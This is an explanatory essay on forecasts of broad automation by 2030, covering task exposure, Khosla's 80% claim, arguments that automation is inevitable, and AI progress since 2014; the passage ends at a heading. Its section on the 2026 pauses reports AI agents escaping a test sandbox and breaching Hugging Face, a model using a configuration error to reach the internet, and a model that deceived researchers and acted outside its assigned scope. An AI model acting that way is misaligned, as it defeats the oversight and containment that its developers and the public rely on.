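# Will most work be automated by 2030? Forecast horizons, the pace of change in AI, and the record of earlier technologies

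## What a forecast of broad automation by 2030 claims

Automation is the use of machines to do work without human labour. Mechanical looms, factory robots and accounting software each took over some of the work people were paid to do. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that handles language, images and decisions that once took a person's judgement, is the latest such technology. Since the chatbot ChatGPT came out in late 2022, several investors and heads of AI companies have predicted that AI will be able to do most current jobs by about 2030. Most economists expect employment to change only a little by then.

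That gap comes partly from real disagreement about AI and partly from people attaching the same year to quite different predictions. It helps to separate those predictions before weighing any evidence.

### Jobs and tasks

Economists who study automation mostly count tasks rather than jobs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, follows the labour economist David Autor in defining a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", such as moving an object or performing a calculation. Most jobs combine many tasks. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson give the example of radiologists, who read scans but also consult with patients, coordinate with other doctors, manage staff, write up findings and keep up with research.

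Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could affect, whatever the effect. A hypothetical radiologist spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week reading scans, 8 writing up findings, 8 talking with patients and colleagues, 4 managing staff and 4 on new research. If AI could affect the scans, the write-ups and the research, 28 of her 40 hours are exposed, or 70%. If software writes and files the reports and nobody looks at them, the hospital has automated 8 hours of work a week. If software marks suspicious spots on each scan and she reads the scans in half the time, that is augmentation. It also frees 8 hours a week, but the hospital still needs her for every scan.

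Whether the hospital then employs fewer radiologists or orders more scans depends on how many scans people want, which an exposure score doesn't measure. Epoch AI points out that many published scores also don't separate full automation from partial automation. One widely used rating counts a task as exposed if a system like ChatGPT could more than double the speed at which people do it. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, reports that by this measure GPT-4, with the software likely to be built around it, could speed up more than half of the tasks of over 46% of workers. Tawil treats such estimates as an upper bound on automation. That bound holds for GPT-4, a model from 2023, but doesn't apply to later models.

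### Three claims under one date

A sentence like "AI will do most jobs by 2030" can carry at least three meanings.

The weakest version of the forecast is a capability claim, that by 2030 AI could do most work to some stated standard, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A stronger version is an adoption claim, that AI will be doing most work by 2030 because firms and people have handed it over. "Broad automation" here has roughly this second meaning, with machines doing more than half of the hours of work that people did in the mid-2020s. The strongest version is a displacement claim, that AI will have put most workers out of work by 2030.

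A machine must be able to do a job before it can be adopted for that job. Even then, it can sit unused for years because it costs too much, because the law reserves the work for licensed professionals, or because customers want a human. Displacement requires more than adoption, since people must lose their old work and also fail to find enough new work. Tawil finds the same structure in the case for mass unemployment, which in his account depends on all three of capable AI, rapid adoption and too few new jobs.

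The record gives little reason to assume that adoption leads to displacement, though people take this step in the forecast for granted more often than any other. Autor and Thompson compare two occupations that 40 years ago seemed likely to be eliminated by computers. Software took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the hard reconciliations to people. Fewer people qualified for the remaining work, so wages rose by 39% while employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the difficult tasks of tracking and pricing and left counting and shelving. More people could do the remaining work, so employment grew by 175% while wages fell by 13%.

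New tasks also appear. US statistical agencies did not recognise "web designer" as an occupation before 1990, or "data scientist" before 2018, and Tawil notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Economists call the assumption that the amount of work is fixed the "lump of labour fallacy".

Workers displaced by automation may not find new work. Tawil gives the example of a supermarket checkout where four kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers. The shop has little reason to hire the other three, because people do not buy much more food when the checkout gets cheaper. Autor and Thompson concede that new work usually goes to people other than those who lost the old work, and that it may arrive too slowly.

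Job displacement is much easier to avoid if adoption takes decades than if it takes the four years implied by a forecast for 2030. If machines do half of all work, total human hours hold steady only if the amount of work, including both old and new tasks, doubles. That requires growth of about 3.5% a year over twenty years, or 19% a year over four. If machines do 80% of the work, the total must grow fivefold, which over four years means roughly 50% a year. Shorter working weeks could spread the remaining hours across more people, so even a large fall in hours need not eliminate the same share of jobs.

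### Vinod Khosla's 80%

Vinod Khosla co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982 and now leads the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. He has made roughly the same forecast since 2023, but the date has moved closer. In March 2023, in Semafor's *Vinod Khosla on how AI will ‘free humanity’*, he said that AI would be capable of 80% of all jobs in 25 years, or around 2048. In his 2024 essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, he estimated that AI can do "80% of 80% of all jobs, maybe more" but gave no year. By July 2025 he had shortened the horizon to five years, telling a podcast that for any economically valuable job, "AI will be able to do 80% of it" (Lutz 2025, *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace 80% of jobs*).

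Vinod Khosla gives the fullest version of the forecast in the transcript that accompanies Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026). He says that from about 2030, AI will be capable of doing "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs". In a May 2026 interview with Shibu, published in *This Billionaire Investor in OpenAI and Instacart* (2026), he said, "I predict AI will be able to do 80% of all jobs by 2030."

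The change from 80% to two-thirds probably comes from the essay, since 80% of 80% is 64%. That figure could mean that AI can do all of the work in 64% of jobs, which would then no longer need a person. It could also mean that AI can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. The total amount of work AI can do may be about the same, but a person would still have to do a fifth of the tasks in each of those jobs. The 2025 wording ("80% of it") fits the second reading and the 2026 wording fits the first, so Khosla does not seem to have settled on one.

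On either reading, this is a claim about capability. His verbs are "can", "able to" and "capable of", and he warns in the essay that not all societies will allow AI to do a job merely because it can. In the 2026 interview, he expected an interim period of augmentation in which each professional trains four "AI interns", and he thought it very unlikely that German companies, which have labour representatives on their boards, would let AI replace jobs. He dates the end of the need to work to 2040. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reports his view that money will stop mattering in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

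Most press coverage lost the distinction between AI being able to do the work and AI replacing the jobs. Fortune (2024) reported the essay as a prediction that AI will replace most jobs. Lutz's 2025 article put the "able to do" quotation under the headline claim that AI "will replace 80% of jobs by 2030". According to a note on the page, generative AI helped with the first draft and an editor checked it. After the 2026 interview, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts education will be free*, wrote that technology "could soon replace some 80% of jobs" directly above a quotation in which Khosla said "capable". Shontell (2026), who had conducted the interview, also summarised him in *Famed investor Vinod Khosla predicts free AI labor* as believing that AI will replace most jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able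 to do 80%*, kept "able to do" in the headline but followed it with "mass unemployment". The Turkish newspaper Sözcü went furthest, claiming in the headline of *Ünlü yatırımcıdan robot vergisi önerisi* that 80% of people will be unemployed in 2030, a displacement claim that Khosla did not make.

He did invite some of it. Moments after the 80% sentence, he asked what happens "when all labor is free" and said that the $15 trillion of US economic output that comes from labour "will mostly go away". He gave no year for that, but a listener who has just heard "2030" will assume he meant 2030.

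Khosla also has a financial interest in the forecast. According to Shontell, he made the first institutional investment in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2019, putting in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. By late February 2026 investors valued the company at $780 billion. A widespread belief that AI will soon do most jobs supports the value of his stake, and in the interview with Shibu he brought up the forecast while explaining why he had backed an AI marketing platform. This interest means that his confidence should not count as independent evidence, although it does not make him wrong. He invested in OpenAI years before he gave the 2030 date, which suggests that he believes the forecast.

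### How much work needs a body

Khosla's list of jobs that AI can do includes farm workers and assembly line workers as well as doctors and accountants. Software alone cannot do physical jobs like farm work, so any figure like 80% depends heavily on how much work is physical.

The usual starting point is Dingel and Neiman's *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), a study from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. It classified every US occupation by whether people could do it entirely from home. It found that 37% of jobs qualified, and because those jobs tend to pay more, they accounted for 46% of all wages. The other 63% of jobs, with 54% of wages, need someone to be physically present for at least part of the work. *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, published by the two economists' own business school, Chicago Booth, describes the 37% as their upper bound.

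Dingel and Neiman measured where people can work and did not consider AI. But a job that someone can do from home on a computer doesn't need a robot, so their split is a reasonable proxy for how much work software could do. Software that did all of those jobs would cover 37% of jobs and 46% of wages. To reach 80% of jobs, machines would also have to do about two in three of the jobs that need physical presence (43 of the remaining 63 percentage points). Even the 64% version would require them to do more than two in five.

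This arithmetic is approximate for two reasons. First, many physical jobs include desk tasks (a nurse writes up notes), so counting hours instead of jobs would put somewhat more work within reach of software. Second, jobs that people can do at home and jobs that they cannot probably complement each other in important ways, as Dingel and Neiman cautioned when writing for CEPR, a network of economists. For example, an architect's office that produces ten times as many drawings still needs builders, and may need more of them.

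Khosla's own numbers for robots show how far adoption could lag behind capability. In his essay, he imagines a million two-legged robots within ten years and a billion within 25. One laboratory robot that could pick lettuce well would be enough to make the capability claim true for that job. But a million robots in the mid-2030s, spread across the world's farms, factories and homes, would leave nearly all of that work to people, unless other kinds of machine did it.

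### From capability to automation, one condition at a time

Most attempts to rate jobs for automation measure what Epoch AI calls "in-principle" automatability. They assess whether AI could technically do the work, leaving out its price, how work would be reorganized around it and society's decisions about using it. The adoption claim depends on these factors too, so it requires several conditions to hold by 2030. The probability that all of them hold is the product of their individual probabilities, provided that each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. The numbers below are invented but plausible.

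| Condition, by 2030 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most work to an acceptable standard | 50% | 50% |
| It costs less than the wages it would replace | 80% | 40% |
| Most firms adopt it for that work | 25% | 10% |
| They reorganise the work so that people leave the tasks | 50% | 5% |

The last row is easy to overlook. A firm can buy an AI system for every employee and still automate very little if a person starts each task, checks each step and approves the result.

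Someone with these beliefs would, without contradiction, give the capability claim a 50% chance and the adoption claim a 5% chance. Displacement also requires that growing demand and new tasks fail to make up for the lost work. If the chance of that is 50%, the probability of displacement is 2.5%. These results depend heavily on the inputs. For example, raising the adoption figure from 25% to 75% increases the probability of broad automation from 5% to 15%.

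People tend to estimate the chance of each condition separately and then multiply, which usually goes wrong because the conditions are not independent. Suppose AI progress up to 2030 is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each of the four conditions independently has a 90% chance of holding, and if it is slow, 30%. Each condition then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying four of those gives 13%. The correct probability that all four hold is the average of 66% in the fast case and just under 1% in the slow case, which is 33%. Multiplying the overall chances understates the probability by more than half, because if AI can do most work by 2030, it is probably also cheap and firms probably feel pressure to use it. Splitting the forecast into more conditions makes the error worse.

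Very rapid progress in AI could also slow its adoption. It might frighten voters into restricting AI, and a surge in demand for computing power could keep AI more expensive than the workers it was supposed to replace.

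## The argument that capital, talent and technology make automation a matter of time

Many people who expect AI to do most work don't start from measurements of what AI systems can do. They start from incentives. Employers spend a great deal on labour, so a machine that did the same work for less would be worth a great deal, and sooner or later somebody will build it. In steps, the argument runs like this:

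1. A machine can in principle do any task that a person can do.
2. Whoever builds such machines can earn a large part of what the world now pays in wages.
3. The money, the skilled people and the working methods for building them are now in place.
4. A firm or country that abstains will fall behind the others, so abstaining cannot last.
5. Therefore machines will come to do nearly all work.

None of the steps in this argument includes a date. The phrase "in principle" also leaves out cost, and automating a job brings no reward until the machine is cheaper than the worker.

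### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the argument most fully in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, which aims at "the full automation of the economy" and sells AI developers simulated work tasks for training their systems. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there.

They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way. Their evidence comes mostly from the history of invention. They argue that once the prerequisites for an invention exist, somebody soon makes it, and often two people make it at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines about a month apart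 in 1937. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent on the same day in 1876 that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. For AI, they estimate from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact with each other, and infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies find whatever else they believe or want. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, street grids, currency, the number zero, tax-collecting bureaucracies and standing armies.

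Nuclear power and human cloning look like counterexamples, since the United States nearly gave up the first and the world has refrained from the second. The paper argues that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Cloning, according to the paper, has been feasible for only about a generation and would take many decades to give anyone a competitive edge. These replies defend a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title, that attempts to forgo a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

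They think AI offers such advantages when it replaces workers but not when it assists them. Someone with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a company with a thousand cleaning robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They accept that AI will mostly assist people in the short run, because its abilities are still limited.

### How much the history supports

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the essay claim by claim. The title likens the essay's outlook to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that builds AI to assist people rather than replace them.

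He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. A lack of suitable animals, which some historians blame, doesn't explain why the Aztecs had no wheelbarrows, or why the Incas loaded cargo onto llamas' backs instead of using carts. Greek craftsmen built a mechanical calculator for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything so complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

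Barnett and colleagues could reply that the wheel and the calculator both came into wide use eventually. Drago expects this reply and calls it unfalsifiable, since a prediction without a deadline can never be proved wrong. He makes the same complaint about "decisive advantage", because whether a technology had one is inferred from whether people developed it early. That complaint is fair when someone judges the advantage afterwards, but AI's advantage can be judged beforehand because governments publish what employers pay in wages.

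The examples of simultaneous invention also leave out things that people could have invented and didn't. Hall and Héroult worked from the same published chemistry, so their inventions were hardly independent. The isolated civilisations were independent, but they converged very slowly. People in Mesopotamia were writing before 3000 BC, and people in Mesoamerica began some two thousand years later. This is compatible with automation being inevitable, but it doesn't help us decide whether to expect it by 2030 or 2130.

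The history of nuclear weapons is good evidence that capital and talent can produce a technology, but weaker evidence that the technology will then be used. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the global stockpile is much smaller than it was in the 1980s. The parallel with AI is loose, though, because a nuclear weapon can deter an enemy without being used, while an employer saves money only once the software does the work.

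Drago argues, more constructively, that people have changed the order in which technologies arrive. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years until it could compete with fossil fuels. The United States reached the Moon long before any market would have paid for the trip. He also cites AI itself. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret would have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return. The energy case can fit Barnett and colleagues' argument, since renewables won by becoming cheap. The AI case is harder for them to explain. If a handful of decisions brought advanced AI forward by decades, as Drago believes, then its date was never fixed and other decisions could push it back.

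Steering AI towards assisting people depends on whether assistive tools can compete with full replacements. Drago gives some reasons to think they can. Individual customers outnumber employers and buy faster, and makers who sell more units learn faster how to cut costs, as happened with solar panels. He admits that this market shrinks if too many customers lose their incomes first, and that both visions are very speculative. Like Mechanize, he also has a product to sell.

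Scholars of technology mostly side with Drago. In *Acting Upon Us*, Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write that science and technology studies has "conclusively rejected" the idea that technology alone shapes society. But this criticism only partly applies to Barnett and colleagues, because they rely heavily on economic incentives, which are part of society. The blogger keller, who accepts much of technological determinism, objects instead in *Water Above the Ocean* that the essay gives no evidence that the automated world would be good.

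### The burden of proof, and belief as a cause

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examined this style of argument nine months before the Mechanize essay. They argue that anyone who says human-level AI is on the horizon has to show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history follows the same pattern over the long run, and that technology will keep growing exponentially, while anyone who calls it inevitable has to be certain of all three. They trace this style of argument back to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

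The burden of proof is somewhat lighter for automation, because an employer who buys software to process invoices needs to know only whether the invoices are right, not whether the software is intelligent. Sceptics have also relied too much on fitted curves. Fisher and Severini describe how the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72%. Internet use in the United States is now about 92%.

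Their point about belief is harder to answer. If companies and governments expect advanced AI to come whatever they do, each has a reason to get there first, and the resulting race brings it closer. They write that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Drago suspects that the essay is meant to spread this belief. Mechanize needs recruits, and he compares its founders to Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet to help start it.

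Barnett and colleagues say that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. Hiring engineers is consistent with that view. But anyone who can hasten automation can change when it happens, and the accuracy of a forecast for 2030 depends on that timing.

### Money, people and methods

The claim that capital, talent and technology are now in place is easiest to support for capital. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, the most any company has raised in a stock market listing, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That month, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

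Sales are much smaller. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and Anthropic more than $11.5 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At that rate, their combined annual sales would be about $73 billion, or half a per cent of the $15 trillion Khosla gives for US labour. The comparison is crude, since AI companies sell worldwide and charge less than the wages they might save. Still, investors are paying mostly for work AI has yet to do.

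This makes finance a possible limit before 2030. Between the first and second quarters, OpenAI's revenue grew by 18%, while its operating loss grew by about a third, from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. If the loss kept growing at that rate, it would total about $104 billion over the next four quarters, more than Anthropic's record listing raised. One quarter's growth is weak evidence of a trend, and operating losses can include pay in shares, which uses no cash. But developers that spend this much depend on investors staying confident. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price within two weeks.

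Drago thinks talent is the main bottleneck in AI. He cites Meta, which offered a single researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and reportedly added another $500 million. Companies don't offer that much when plenty of people can do the job. AI may ease the shortage. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN.

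Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, credits the acceleration his company saw in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. That supports the view that spending more on known methods brings progress. One of his measures is a model's error in predicting the next fragment of text in a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they would be. So even a developer who could predict the error for 2030 would not know which jobs the model could do.

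Physical supply sets another limit. Training needs data centres, which need electricity, processors and memory chips, and a shortage of any one holds up the rest. If a developer quadruples the computing power behind its largest training run every year, the run will be 256 times as large after four years. Even if chips become four times as energy-efficient over that period, the run will need 64 times as much electricity. If it draws 100 megawatts today, it would then draw 6.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. The developer could train for longer or spread the run over several sites, and better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. But power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build, so work on most of those that will be running in 2030 must begin well before then.

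Training data may also run short. Fisher and Severini describe two worries: that a system which learns by copying people won't do better than people, and that systems trained on the output of other AI systems get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and gets a reward when it succeeds, partly avoids both problems. It needs tasks with checkable results more than new human writing. A computer can check in seconds whether a program runs, but it may take years to find out whether a manager chose the right person for a job.

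Fisher and Severini also cite a finding that research productivity across many industries halves about every 13 years, because new ideas get harder to find. To keep progress steady, research effort would have to grow by about 5.5% a year. That becomes a serious burden over several decades, but over the four years to 2030 it is a total increase of 24%, which developers growing at the present pace could easily manage.

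### From "eventually" to "by 2030"

Even if every step of the argument is sound, it implies only that automation will come eventually. A forecast of 2030 also requires a premise about speed, for example that AI will be able to do most work by 2028 and that employers will hand the work over within two years. Simultaneous invention suggests that somebody will build a machine soon after the last missing piece becomes available, but we can't use it to predict when that will happen for a machine that could replace an electrician. Developers of self-driving cars had money, talent and a huge market, and they still missed the dates they had announced.

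Someone can be certain that broad automation will come and still have little idea when. If they are sure it will arrive between 2027 and 2100, and think every year equally likely, they should give it about a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If they are instead sure it will arrive by 2046, the chance rises to 20%. Justifying the earlier deadline requires separate evidence, such as measurements of what AI can do and how fast firms adopt it.

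Barnett and colleagues give no date, and they concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", but they rule out giving the technology up for good. Some of their examples of failed control involve delays long enough to matter for a 2030 forecast. They count US restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s as a failure because the policy collapsed within five years, but a five-year delay starting in December 2026 would last until December 2031. China kept silk-making from spreading to the West for centuries, even though the profits were enormous.

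The founders' personal forecasts are not especially early either. Erdil has put the full automation of remote work well after 2030. In a 2025 passage that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that there was about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and two in three within 100 years. This is a forecast about wages, not the timing of automation, and the two need not move together. But Barnett evidently thinks some of the largest effects could be many decades away.

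### The pauses of 2026

The most recent evidence about delay comes from AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the hold to affect later releases but not the next ones, according to 刘. Monitoring is a permanent expense, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% more computing for the work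 it monitors.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for other ways out. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

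OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and expected to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, citing the Wall Street Journal). In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". This failure matters for automation as well as safety, because an employer would have to keep someone watching the system.

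Customers did not wait long for something better. In late October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of the previous Terra model. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model matches the older GPT-6 Astra on a set of professional tasks for a tenth of the price per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, two to seven weeks after the cancelled model would have come out.

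Anthropic's delay is longer, and no incident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. UA.News reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to competitive pressure.

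These pauses do little to change a forecast for 2030. Six weeks is about 3% of the time left until the end of that year. If every leading developer lost two months of each year to pauses, four years of progress would take nearly five, and a forecast that was otherwise right would come true in the autumn of 2031. The pauses were also voluntary, and the companies took them at different times while competitors carried on. This fits the argument of Barnett and colleagues, since the pauses slowed development without stopping it. However, both companies stopped work they badly wanted to do, though no law required it, and OpenAI did so while losing billions of dollars a quarter. They had found that more capable models were harder to contain, which suggests that safeguards may take more time and money as the models improve.

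Longer delays would probably require an agreement or a law. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers accept a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. Exame points out that the limit would be hard to define, because companies train on different data and can make a model more capable after pretraining without changing its score on the prediction measure. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have suggested flexible limits. Amodei wants a federal law that would let a regulator block the release of a model it considers too dangerous. All of these were still proposals in early December.

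An agreement of this kind would test the claim that companies that abstain fall behind. A company that stops alone is soon overtaken, but if all the leading companies stop together, nobody overtakes them until developers outside the agreement catch up. The delay therefore depends on how far behind those developers are. If they are six months behind, a joint pause would delay advances at the frontier by about six months. A delay of several years would require either a much larger lead or an agreement that also covered the outside developers, including those in other countries.

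## How much AI changes in a dozen years

The years since 2014 provide good evidence about the missing premise of how fast AI changes, because researchers in 2014 were already testing AI on several of the tasks they use today.

### The same tasks in 2014 and 2026

By 2014, programs had already made most of their gains on ImageNet, the main test of image recognition. ImageNet was an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right category was not among its five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014. The organisers also tested two people, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports their errors as 5.1% and 12.0%. Months later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a program with an error of 4.94%. The 2017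 winner reached 2.25%, and the organisers retired the contest. After 2014, the error on this test could fall by less than seven more points. The larger change is that current models answer open questions about a picture, which ImageNet did not test.

Machine translation went from plainly worse than a professional's work to roughly level with it. WMT, the main conference on machine translation, holds an annual contest in which annotators mark errors in both a human translation and the machines' versions. The human version came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024 (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026, *REBEAL*). Some of these human translations were poor, and 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages contained at least one error, depending on the language pair. WMT chose harder texts in 2025, and the human version was still in the top group for only six of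 15 pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For one of its 2026 contests, WMT planned to compare entries with machine translations that people or software had checked (WMT, 2026).

AI still mistranslates some difficult sentences. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples that most leading models got wrong. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." A Czech translator has to choose between a male and a female word for "nurses", and Google Translate and the leading models from Google and OpenAI all wrongly chose the female one. On 911 of the hardest text examples, the best model passed about 42%. Contributors could submit only examples that most models failed, so the score is low by design and is a poor guide to how well models translate everyday text.

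Programming has no score from 2014 to compare with today's, because hardly any system attempted it. At the time, Microsoft Excel could infer a short rule for rearranging text from one or two examples, and code editors could complete a half-typed name. By 2026 AI systems were writing long programs. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes one that turned two mathematics papers into about 27,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Scores for everyday programming are less trustworthy. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular test, models try to fix real faults in open-source software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, OpenAI examined 138 of the test's harder problems and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models had seen some of the problems in training.

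Mathematics has the best record at both ends of the period. In 2014 a team finished Flyspeck, a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. The proof took 20 to 30 person-years to write. *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck* (Kaliszyk and Urban, 2012) tested how much of that labour a program could have saved. The program had 30 seconds to prove each of the project's 14,185 theorems, using only what came earlier in the project. It proved 39% without help. Most of these were small steps that a mathematician would hardly stop to explain.

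In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that former medallists graded the proofs, and that a Google system got the same score with official certification. By January 2026 models were also proving conjectures left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though one of these conjectures turned out to be an exercise from a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

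Such successes are hard to count. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that ran AI over 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open. The AI settled 13, five with apparently new solutions and eight by finding old solutions in the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that developers announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. To address this, it provides a fixed list of 68 conjectures, all still open in August 2026, which a system has to settle with a machine-checked proof.

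Robots have changed least. In 2010 a robot in a Berkeley laboratory took more than 20 minutes to fold a towel it had never seen. Robots are now faster and can follow spoken or written instructions, but they still fail often. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a robot succeeded 92.5% of the time on short one-armed tasks of a kind it had trained on, and 72% of the time when it needed both arms. If one failure spoils a job, a robot with a 92.5% success rate would complete ten such steps in a row only 46% of the time. *HEIR* (2026) tested openly available models in ordinary household scenes, but did not score them because they failed so badly. After extra training, the best one picked up an object and put it somewhere else in 68% of attempts. Companies may have better robots that they don't share, but these results still matter for any forecast as high as Khosla's 80% of jobs.

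### The methods that came in between

Most of the progress in language, code and mathematics came from four changes of method, each of which built on the one before.

The first was attention, which researchers introduced for translation in September 2014. Earlier neural networks squeezed a whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers before translating it, and lost track of long sentences. With attention, the network gives each word in the sentence a score for how relevant it is to the word it is working on. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one and takes a weighted average. If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, the weight of word i is

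wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. In the sentence about the nurses, a network that gave "men's" a high weight while translating "nurses" would have the information needed to choose the male word.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, relies almost entirely on attention. Earlier networks processed a sentence one word at a time, so each step could start only after the previous one had finished. A transformer processes all the words of a training text at once, which lets developers spread the work over thousands of processors.

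That made large-scale pretraining practical. A developer trains one big transformer to predict the next fragment of text across much of the internet. The model learns some translation and programming because it needs them to predict how a French translation or a half-written program continues. In 2014, each task needed its own system and labelled examples. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to larger scale.

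Since about 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model writes out its reasoning at length, and training rewards it when the final answer is correct. These models try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, whereas pretrained models tended to answer immediately. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, ten months before the Olympiad result. The same training made agents much more useful. For instance, when Lean rejects a step in a proof, an agent can read the error message and fix the step.

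These advances have helped robots much less. The internet holds trillions of words but few recordings of exactly how a hand moves and how hard it grips. A robot that learns by trial and error has to practice in real time, or in a simulation that gets the physics slightly wrong.

### What someone in 2014 could have foreseen

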